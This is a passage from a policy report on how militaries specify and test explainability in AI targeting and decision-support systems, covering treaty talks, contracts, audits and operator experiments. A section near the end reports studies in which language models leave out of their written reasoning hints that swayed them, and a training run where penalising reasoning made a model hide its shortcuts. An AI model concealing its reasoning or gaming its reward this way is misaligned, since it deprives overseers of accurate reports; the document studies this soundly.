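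The experts adopted a report in September 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls it heavily watered down. The convention's parties met in Geneva that November to decide what to do next. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and on 21 November the parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site.

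These talks will not produce a duty to make weapons explainable any time soon. Because the parties decide by consensus, any one of them can block a clause. In March, bdnews24 (2026) reported that Russia and the United States both argue that existing law is sufficient. Even the legal status of a future clause is in dispute. In March, the draft presented one group of measures as additional to states' legal obligations, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked for that wording to be deleted so that the measures could become legal requirements (*Box IV*, 2026).

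### Voluntary declarations and national policies

States have agreed on more in non-binding texts. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. Endorsements later rose from 32 states to 54, according to *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*. The declaration covers military AI in general, including decision-support software. It calls for methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that relevant defence staff can audit, and for training that helps users understand a system's limits. These provisions are again close to the Pentagon's "traceable" principle, and they do not require reasons for individual outputs.

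The Blueprint for Action from the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, says that relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace the outputs of military AI, and that work to improve explainability should continue. For the drone, those outputs would include the label "tank". The blueprint is more explicit about outputs than NATO's principle, but it is voluntary and doesn't say what would count as an adequate explanation. Support was weaker at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

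Among other militaries, Australia has published the most practical material. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a 2021 report from its defence science organisation, includes traceability among its five main topics and outlines a plan in which contractors would show how they will deal with legal and ethical risks. The report is not official policy. The French defence ministry's 2019 AI strategy stresses trustworthy systems and human control. The Israeli military says its targeting software only assists analysts, who must check each target themselves, but it does not appear to have published any rule on what the software must show them. China called for human control of military AI in a 2021 position paper to the UN weapons convention, but no public Chinese document appears to set explainability requirements for the equipment its forces buy.

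## What do contracts ask suppliers to deliver?

American, British and NATO policies leave most decisions about explanation to whoever writes the contract, and very few contracts for military AI are public. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, covers four Pentagon purchases chosen from a classified list of over 200 AI activities. People without a security clearance can read a review of one Pentagon office's worksheets for suppliers, some European funding calls, a memorandum on contract terms and auditors' accounts of a few purchases, but not the full specification of an autonomous weapon. These documents are too few to show what most contracts contain, but they show several ways a demand for explanation goes unmet.

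### The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, often by paying companies for prototypes. In November 2021 it published guidelines for applying the Defense Department's AI principles to that work. DIU's technical director for AI said the guidelines would help companies build in "fairness, accountability and transparency" at each step (Vergun, *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*).

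The guidelines consist of questions on worksheets for three stages: planning, development and deployment. The supplier, the military customer and DIU's programme manager must all address them. Topics include possible harms, plans for handling errors and the choice of performance measures. The drone's maker might have to write down what would happen if the classifier labelled a civilian lorry a tank, and how anyone would notice the mistake.

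Eleven suppliers tried the guidelines in 2022. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* says that some companies could not tell whether the worksheets were law, contract terms or advice, and consulted their lawyers. DIU answered that no statute requires the worksheets but a contract may, and that a company under such a contract usually shows compliance by getting DIU to accept a completed worksheet.

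DIU counts the worksheet process as a success if the team has found and documented the problems, even if it has not solved them, so an accepted worksheet does not mean that the system works. The drone's maker could write that its classifier may be relying on mud, describe the risk well, and pass. DIU has a good reason for this rule, because it wants suppliers to admit weaknesses without fearing legal or contractual trouble. The warning about mud would be useful to a test engineer, but the buyer still needs a separate test to decide whether to take delivery.

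DIU estimates that each worksheet takes two to six hours, so all three would take six to 18 hours, and more for risky projects. Several suppliers at first gave answers too short to judge. Each project also needed a DIU programme manager, a technical expert and help from a dedicated team, and DIU said it was fortunate to have technical staff who knew the subject.

DIU reports that even with this support, suppliers "often deprioritized" tools for explaining and observing their models, either because the tools were hard to add to existing software or because the companies lacked the staff. Military customers rarely set money aside to monitor a model after deployment, and many relied on suppliers to monitor themselves. DIU knew of no case in which defence staff had audited an AI system already in use.

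DIU's most practical advice is to include the work on responsible AI in the first statement of work, the part of a contract that describes the job, so that suppliers can plan and price it. A supplier on a fixed price has little reason to build an explanation tool that nobody budgeted for. DIU also suggests asking bidders about responsible AI before choosing a supplier, because the companies that understood it best tended to perform better overall. The evidence for this is weak, with only 11 suppliers and no published figures, but asking takes a buyer very little effort.

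### Maven and the new American contract terms

The GAO study of April 2026 covers 13 AI purchases by four federal agencies and the 44 contracts and agreements used to make them. The Pentagon's four purchases were an Air Force chatbot, an Army programme for developing and testing AI, targeting software for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle, and Maven. Maven uses computer vision to find possible targets in imagery for people to assess, which is much the same job as the drone's classifier does.

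Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO auditors that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted the technology as quickly as possible. As a result, the officials could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables. They have since added more AI requirements to follow-on contracts, including measures of how well the models perform. These measures should help with problems such as a classifier that misses tanks, but GAO's account of the improved contracts does not mention explanations of the models' outputs.

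The officials also found it hard to decide which rights to data and intellectual property the government needed. They held a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting staff to work on suitable wording, and still wanted more training afterwards. In a civilian case from the same study, the Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share a damage-assessment model's outputs with other federal and state bodies because it had not obtained the necessary rights when it awarded the contract. If the drone's contract had the same gap, an accident investigator from another agency might be unable to get the stored labels.

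Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum introduced the "any lawful use" clause and also ordered that systems come with documentation "sufficient for third-party integration without prime contractor support" (quoted in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Navy engineering officer's paper on buying military AI; Courtney, 2026). The order requires a supplier to explain how other software can connect to its product, but not how the product reaches its answers. The documentation could still help the drone's operator indirectly. If the documented interface passes on all the classifier's scores, another company could build a display that shows the runner-up label.

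### European calls and British silence

The European Defence Fund pays companies and research bodies to develop military technology together. Its calls for proposals are public and unusually detailed, but they lead to grants rather than purchases, so a national army that buys the result has to write its own contract.

The European Commission's *2026 call topic descriptions* (2025) includes a €15 million topic on decontaminating troops and equipment after a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Proposals must include a decision-support tool that weighs the time a procedure takes against operational needs, using data on weather and supplies. The tool must have an expert mode and a simpler mode for laypeople in emergencies. This specifies who has to understand the software and in what situation, so it is more specific than the Pentagon's "relevant personnel". But the topic does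 not require the tool to log its advice or give reasons for it.

One of the preparatory studies for the tool must include a decision tree for choosing the level of decontamination. The fund did not ask for a readable model, but it would get one if the developers built the tool around that tree, because users could follow the path to each recommendation.

A €23 million topic in the same programme concerns swarms of small robots and drones that help soldiers understand what is happening around them. Beyond the Horizon's *EDF 2026 What the Calls Are Really Asking For* lists "user-friendly operator-swarm interaction" among its operational demands. Like "explainable", "user-friendly" is hard to test until somebody specifies the users and the task. According to EUDIS, the EU's defence innovation scheme, the funded teams must take part in experiments in a common test environment, under realistic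 scenarios. DARPA dropped a similar plan for its explainability programme. If the organisers of the EU experiments measured how well operators understood each swarm, buyers could compare the results.

It is harder to find out what British contracts require. JSP 936 only recommends that contracts address people's need to understand the AI, and the ministry's senior officers for responsible AI have asked for more consistent terms. The detailed requirements for ASGARD, the British Army's project to find and strike targets faster, do not appear to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether its suppliers have to explain a recommended target, or even keep a record of it.

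| Document | What it asks of the supplier | Does acceptance depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| DIU worksheets | Written answers on harms, errors, performance measures and monitoring | It can, if the contract requires completed worksheets |
| Early Maven contracts | Weekly deliverables, without adequate AI requirements | Officials could not enforce them |
| Later Maven contracts | Measures of model performance and clearer data rights | The measures are meant to let officials judge what suppliers deliver |
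| January 2026 memorandum | Interface documentation and permission for any lawful use | Only if the contract includes the terms |
| EU decontamination topic | A decision-support tool with expert and layperson modes | Proposals must include both modes to get a grant |
| EU swarm topic | User-friendly interaction and participation in common trials | Funded teams must take part in the trials |

### What GAO found in ten projects

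GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on 14 October 2026, gives a broader but less detailed picture. GAO examined how the Pentagon applies Responsible AI, including the six tenets in the deputy secretary's 2021 memorandum. It surveyed the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, two combatant commands (Special Operations and Cyber) and three defence agencies about one AI project each. The ten projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

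Four of the ten officials who replied to the survey said that the requirements for their projects were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", as quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) makes the stronger claim that *none* of the requirements for those four projects matched the tenets. Seven officials said that someone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and three did not know. Six said that their offices had identified risks in operational use.

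The tenets also cover governance, the workforce and cooperation with allies, so these figures measure something much broader than explainability. A project could have an excellent operator display and still fall short of the tenets, or satisfy most of them with a classifier that nobody can explain. The survey is also too small to show how common the problem is, since it covered ten of at least 378 projects in the department, and NPR notes that some of the ten were at an early stage.

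The answers are still useful because they concern requirements, which come between policy and contract. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, "so it's not a department instruction", although the department had signalled that people should follow them.

EconoTimes reports that the projects did better on governance, where all ten had taken at least one step and nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. An oversight body can ask whether the drone's operator will understand the label, but the supplier only has to act on the answer if it is written into the contract.

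The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which was supposed to help, was short of staff. The Pentagon authorised ten posts for it in 2023, including an AI ethicist, and had filled three by February 2026. Officials doubted they would fill the rest while the department reorganised the AI office. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for Responsible AI were unfinished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The working council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because its organisers were busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department said they had problems during that time that the council could have helped with.

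EconoTimes reports that the survey ran from June to August 2025, months before Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026. The link between tenets and requirements was already weak before the strategy, so the administration's push for speed is not the main reason for these answers.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter setting out its duties and how often it meets, and that it address the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both, but a GAO representative told NPR that by 22 October it had done neither. These steps would help people who already want advice, but they would not give contracting officers a clause about explanation.

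### Why the demand weakens on the way to a contract

The simplest reason is that nobody has given buyers contract language to use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that neither the Pentagon nor the individual services had guidance on acquiring AI, although service officials said it would be useful. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to write some. By May 2025 it had produced a strategy and several plans, and GAO rated the recommendation as partly addressed. The Army, Navy and Air Force were supposed to write their own guidance after the Pentagon's, so GAO's recommendations to them were also still open. The Air Force has a guidebook, written with MIT, which Courtney considers the best of the services' processes, but it is informal and programme offices use it inconsistently.

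In April 2026, officials at all the agencies that GAO studied said they had had to work out on their own how to buy AI, and that vetted contract terms would help. The agencies did not systematically record what they learned from each purchase. A drone buyer who reads in a directive that technology must be "explainable by relevant personnel" therefore has no standard clause to copy, and may not have a data scientist to help write one, because all the agencies reported a shortage of experts. The easiest option is to copy the directive's phrase into the specification, but that leaves the supplier to decide what the phrase means.

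Suppliers often cite trade secrets when they refuse to explain more. Bot Mutiny reports that, in GAO's October survey, the Air Force complained that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. DIU's experience suggests that buyers can often overcome this objection. One of its suppliers did not want to describe how it checked an algorithm for unintended bias, in case that revealed commercially sensitive information. DIU promised confidentiality and explained that it wanted the measures the company used, not the source code, which it called neither necessary nor sufficient to answer the question. The supplier then had no further objections.

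DIU was right about source code, which would not show why the drone labelled a vehicle a tank. A test engineer would learn more from error rates on different kinds of ground, a description of the training images and permission to run new images through the model, and the supplier would disclose less. Descriptions of training data can also be sensitive, and a buyer can get them more easily before signing the contract, while the supplier still wants the order.

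The Pentagon can ask for less when it buys a finished commercial product. It often accepts the seller's standard licence, which can restrict use to particular programmes, users or environments, as Courtney explains. A licence for one drone unit might not let an outside test team run the classifier. Presidential orders in 2025 directed agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable, so such purchases will probably become more common. Price may also make buyers reluctant to add an explanation tool. Officials for the XM-30 combat vehicle told GAO about proposals to license AI for around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army declined and is looking for cheaper terms.

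Sometimes a buyer gets AI without asking for it, so the contract doesn't require the supplier to explain it. A civilian agency in GAO's sample bought software for tracking building maintenance and got a chatbot with it, which the supplier had offered as an extra.

Fast purchasing routes add to the problem, though they do not rule out requiring explanations. The Pentagon can use "other transaction agreements", which are mostly exempt from federal procurement rules. In July 2025 it signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. These agreements can include almost any term, including a demanding one about explanation. But the two sides negotiate more of the terms themselves, and GAO had earlier found that such agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency. Reusing an existing contract is also quick. The Federal Emergency Management Agency did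 this to meet a deadline for software that helps communities plan for disasters, then found that it could not make the supplier test the software after the award.

Hegseth's January memorandum shortens the time further by calling for arrangements that let the Pentagon deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release. It makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. According to Courtney, the services routinely take three to six months or longer just to authorise software for their networks. A supplier that had to revalidate its explanations for every new version would be at a disadvantage. The memorandum also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The explainability clause in Directive 3000.09 is not statutory, so the board could presumably waive it.

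Courtney proposes a remedy that would not slow purchases much. A binding instruction would require every AI contract to include a model card and a data card. The data card would describe where the training and test data came from, how people labelled it and what it lacks. Both cards would form part of a larger "AI bill of materials", which would also list any ready-made models inside the product, the results of attempts to fool it and the government's rights to each part. He thinks the department could issue the instruction within 90 days.

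The proposal would give the drone's test engineer much of what she needs, and its rights list would establish in advance who may run the model. The proposal would do little for the operator, because all the documents describe the system in general. Someone would still have to specify the operator's display and the records of each flight.

### Rewriting "shall be explainable" for the drone

Suppose an army is buying the unarmed version of the drone, and the draft specification reads "the classifier shall be explainable". The supplier delivers a manual and a heat map. The army is unhappy but cannot show that the supplier has broken the contract, because any test would depend on what "explainable" means.

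The three requirements below could replace that sentence. They are illustrative and do not come from any contract. A real project would choose its own numbers based on the risk and early trials.

| Who needs it | Requirement | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| Accident investigator | For every label on the operator's screen, the system shall store the frame, all scores, the software version, the screen's contents and the operator's command, with times. | After trial flights, engineers pick 500 labels at random and rerun the stored frames on the stored software version. The system passes if no record is missing and every rerun gives the same label, with scores within 0.01. |
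| Operator | Within one second of a new label, the screen shall show the runner-up label, both scores and a warning if the scene is outside tested conditions. | Thirty operators with standard training each judge 60 recorded scenes, 20 of them wrongly labelled, in ten seconds per scene. The system passes if they reject at least 80 per cent of the wrong labels and at most 10 per cent of the correct ones. |
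| Test engineer | On request, the system shall highlight the tenth of the image that most affected the score. | On 1,000 images that the supplier has never seen, engineers blur the highlighted area, then restore it and blur an equal area elsewhere. The system passes if blurring the highlighted area lowers the score more in at least 90 per cent of images. |

The records test allows a small difference in scores because the same network can give slightly different numbers on different processors. The test also checks that someone can use the records, which a requirement to "keep logs" would not do.

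The operators' test must limit both how often operators accept wrong labels and how often they reject correct ones. Without the second limit, a display that scared operators into rejecting every label would pass. A supplier may object that its payment should not depend on how well army-trained operators perform. This objection is fair, and the buyer can address it by specifying the training course in the contract or paying the supplier to provide it.

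The blurring test works like the deletion test for heat maps. Because blurring any part of an image can change the score, the engineers compare the effect of blurring the highlighted area with the effect of blurring other areas. A highlight over mud would pass this test if the classifier relied on mud, so the contract also needs to set a limit on errors for tanks on roads, grass and snow.

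## Do explanations improve operators' decisions?

In most experiments outside DARPA's programme, explanations made people more willing to accept a machine's advice. Results are mixed on whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad, which is what a military buyer is paying for. Only a few of these experiments used military personnel, and fewer still showed them explanations.

An operator may accept bad advice because of automation bias, or reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion. A display that reduces one error may increase the other.

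### Soldiers and cadets

The most relevant military evidence comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, used a replica of an AI decision-support system for targeting. According to the abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and explanatory features on the screen reduced this aversion. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), apparently about the same work, adds that more detailed information closed the gap between the groups and that the researchers found no automation bias. Its author also calls this a single study with clear limitations.

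The Israeli result is evidence against the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever the software proposes. It is weaker evidence that explanations improve decisions. The abstract reports "more thoughtful evaluations", but soldiers who are less averse to the software accept its recommendations more readily, which improves decisions only when the recommendations are right. An experiment can show such an improvement only if its scenarios have right and wrong answers.

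*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 on aircraft identification, a task that has right answers. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadet then received advice said to come from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

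On the easier images, where a careful look could reveal the correct answer, cadets switched to wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of the trials analysed, and members of the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include many trials in which the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice only, the rates estimated with a statistical model are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Both groups did not follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of all the trials analysed, though this may partly reflect confidence in their first answers rather than distrust of the algorithm.

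The cadets were also more accurate in practice, getting 77 per cent of the images right compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than chance. The gap remains after controlling for this difference in accuracy, but the experiment cannot prove that military training caused the gap.

Cadets in the West Point experiment saw no explanations, only a sentence about how far the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the researchers described it as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still being tested. The researchers assigned these descriptions at random, whether or not the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to a claim that had no bearing on accuracy, although Kahn and colleagues see the result as a sign of well-calibrated trust. A supplier's assurance about its drone classifier could influence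 operators in the same way, so the buyer should check it before putting it in the manual.

The public comparison group came from a larger survey by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. They estimate that, after advice from an algorithm, people with the least background in AI changed their answers 20 per cent of the time, those with slightly more background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. A short course on AI might therefore make operators more trusting before it makes them more careful. The survey compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so this is only a reason to test a course before relying on it.

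Bad advice did more damage in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, in which participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. According to UC Merced, their first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time, but their final choices, made after unreliable advice from a robot, were right about 50 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell even though they had seen pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, and interviews suggested that they took the task seriously.

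The Australian Army Research Centre raises another possibility, that these tools have little or no effect because personnel pay little attention to them. In that case, an explanation would make no difference either.

### How explanations persuade people of wrong answers

Many early studies reported that explanations improved decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*, found a common weakness in these studies. The AI was much better at the task than the people were. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help about 75 per cent. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, but the AI would still have scored higher without them.

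Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

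On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw the AI's highlights for its answer reached 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence scores on any of the three tasks. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and, on the beer reviews and logic questions, to lower it when the AI was wrong. A human expert wrote the arguments for the logic questions, so better writing would not necessarily have solved the problem, since a good argument for a wrong answer is still persuasive.

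The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, explaining its answer improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent compared with showing its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes themselves and learned to rely on the AI less. Similarly, a highlight over mud could warn a drone operator who can see that the vehicle has no turret, but would be less useful if the vehicle were a blur.

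The researchers also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Showing the drone classifier's second most likely label is a sensible idea, but a buyer would still have to test whether it helps.

### Where explanations helped

Some of the clearest benefits appear in laboratory versions of drone supervision. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 Australian students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and route conditions such as rain. Software recommended one of the two and was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to accept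 its advice or choose the other vehicle.

For half the missions, the screen also showed how the software had calculated each score. If the software had failed to account for rain on a route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the software's chart, so a participant could find the mistake by comparing the two.

With the fuller display, participants accepted about 91 per cent of the right recommendations, up from about 86 per cent. They also made correct decisions about a second faster and found the work easier. But they rejected 73 per cent of the wrong recommendations, barely changed from 72 per cent, even though the display had exposed the mistakes.

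Half of the participants also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in its advice. This made no overall difference, but they rejected more of the "somewhat" confident advice, including advice that was right.

An operator might think harder if the software gave her its analysis without a recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* with 142 students on a similar task. Without a recommendation, participants were slightly better at noticing errors in the analysis (94 per cent against 93) but chose the right vehicle less often (85 per cent against 89). The analysis improved accuracy only when it came with a recommendation, although the statistical support for that contrast is weak.

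Other studies of this kind have had better and worse results. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* includes work in which a more transparent display helped people both accept right proposals and reject wrong ones. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* says transparency typically helps, but cites studies that found no benefit and others in which people made worse decisions because they agreed with the automation too readily.

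The explanations that helped were mostly ones people could check. In the vehicle task, participants could compare the software's sums with the map, and in the book review task they could read the text. An operator who sees a heat map over a distant vehicle has much less to compare it with, unless she also has a second sensor or another source of intelligence.

Participants' expertise and motivation may matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while several of the nine recruited online workers with no stake in the answer. The survey's subtotals do not add up, so this is only a rough pattern.

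Wrong suggestions can also mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced readers and from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced.

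Soldiers are also often tired, unlike most laboratory volunteers. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, fatigue made people more confident in their false alarms. A tired operator may be less inclined to look for a reason to doubt the label.

### A worked example with 100 recommendations

In this example, which uses invented figures, the drone's software recommends 100 targets, of which 90 are right. Explanations raise the operator's acceptance of right recommendations from 80 to 90 per cent, and of wrong ones from 40 to 60 per cent.

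| Out of 100 recommendations | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right ones accepted | 72 | 81 |
| Right ones rejected | 18 | 9 |
| Wrong ones accepted | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 6 | 4 |
| Correct decisions in total | 78 | 85 |

A supplier could truthfully report that explanations raised the operator's accuracy from 78 to 85 per cent, even though the number of wrong acceptances also rose by half.

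Psychologists have a way to tell whether the operator has become more discerning or just more agreeable. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment on different ways of presenting AI advice, uses these two measures:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of right recommendations that operators accept, and F is the share of wrong ones they accept. Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50 per cent at zero. A higher d′ means operators are better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and a lower c means they are more willing to accept any recommendation, right or wrong.

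In the invented example, d′ falls slightly, from 1.09 to 1.03, and c drops from −0.29 to −0.77. The explanations have made the operator more inclined to agree with the advice, but no better at telling whether it is right. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15 with the fuller display, so participants became better at telling right advice from wrong, although c also fell.

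The value of the operator's extra agreement depends on its consequences. The explanations lead to nine more right acceptances and two more wrong ones, so on a simple count of harms and benefits, they are worthwhile if a wrong acceptance does less than 4.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. If accepting a recommendation only sends a second drone for a closer look, a mistake wastes some fuel and a few minutes, and the explanations are clearly worthwhile.

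If acceptance means a strike, the two extra mistakes could be attacks on civilian lorries. The army can often find a missed tank again later, but it can't undo a strike. Risking the extra mistakes is easier to defend when a missed target is about to kill people, such as a missile approaching a ship. Even then, a good average does not settle whether a strike is lawful, because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that each target is military. For most strikes on vehicles, an army would do better to use the explanation to decide what to examine next, and to require separate evidence before anyone fires.

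The balance also depends on the software's accuracy. If only 50 of the 100 recommendations were right, the same changes in acceptance would lead to five more right acceptances and ten more wrong ones. An explanation that helped overall in trials could therefore do net harm in weather or terrain where the classifier fails more often.

### What the Patriot crews lacked

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado in March, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, including errors in the automated tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

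In 2004 the Ministry of Defence published the findings of the British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The board reported that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and that the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed it heading straight for them. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

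Explaining the label would probably have made matters worse. The system could have truthfully reported that the object's speed and flight path fitted its criteria for an anti-radiation missile and that the object had not identified itself, all of which supported firing. But the criteria were broad enough to fit a friendly jet coming in to land, and the screen did not show this to the crew.

The crew needed to know how often, and under what conditions, the Patriot mistook aircraft for missiles, but the inquiry found that their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. They also needed a second source of information. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown a returning aircraft. A general understanding of the system would have helped them more than reasons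 for an individual output.

Teaching crews to distrust automation would not be a safe remedy either. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the output under extreme stress.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a paragraph for its operator, whereas a classifier gives only a label and a score. NATO's Maven already includes language models, and other armed forces are considering them. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, describes AI agents that would make recommendations, such as routes for troops and supplies. Each recommendation would come with a justification that a person could trace to the data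 sources consulted.

The model generates its written explanation from patterns learned in training, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes the calculation behind the recommendation. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This is better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a justification written afterwards, because the model uses the written steps to produce the answer, but the steps can still leave out something that affected the result.

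Researchers at Anthropic tested for such omissions in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and examining cases where a hint changed the model's answer (Chen, Benton and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Both models are now old, but the problem persists.

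*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) gives a newer example. During one training run, engineers accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise its models' written reasoning.

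A military buyer could cause the same problem by accident. Suppose a language model explains the drone's labels, and army reviewers reject every explanation that mentions mud. If the supplier trains the model on those rejections, it may learn to write about turrets while the labels still depend on mud. The explanations would look better but be less useful. The buyer should ask the supplier to fix the reliance on mud without penalizing explanations that mention it.

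Fluent writing may also make people more trusting. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that confident language from generative models increases automation bias, but the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people followed well-written arguments to wrong answers on the logic questions, which gives some reason for concern.

With the traceable sources in the Brazilian proposal, a staff officer could open the cited weather report and check whether it forecasts floods on the northern route. But this would not show whether the forecast determined the recommendation. To find that out, a test engineer could remove the report, run the request again and see whether the recommended route changed.

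Testing how an explanation affects operators requires recording their judgement before they read it. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this for people judging simulated cyberattacks on drones. It logs each decision before and after they use a chat interface or a dashboard, so the researchers can count how often someone abandons a correct judgement for wrong advice. Armed forces could do the same in their own trials. AFCEA reports that the US Air Force's DASH 3 experiment on choosing courses of action rotated American, Canadian and British operators with different levels of experience through the same exercise. Giving half of such a group recommendations with reasons, and the other half the same recommendations without them, would test whether the reasons improve decisions, which is the evidence buyers need most.

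## Can testing take the place of explanation?

If explanations often fail to improve operators' decisions, an armed force might stop requiring them and ask only for proof that its equipment works. JSP 936 tends toward this view when it says that performance is what matters. For an operator with seconds to decide, a good test record is probably more useful than an explanation. But showing that a system rarely fails takes a great many trials, and the results quickly go out of date in war. The engineers who run the trials also need explanations.

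### The case for relying on results

Commanders have always relied on weapons and people whose choices they cannot fully explain. Few could say how a missile's seeker picks out its target, or why an experienced scout distrusts one barn and not the next. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024) argues that the same attitude suits AI. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. The guns that defend ships against missiles, for example, mostly go by an object's speed and heading. Wood argues that if soldiers can predict when an autonomous weapon will work and when it won't, they don't also need to be able to explain its actions.

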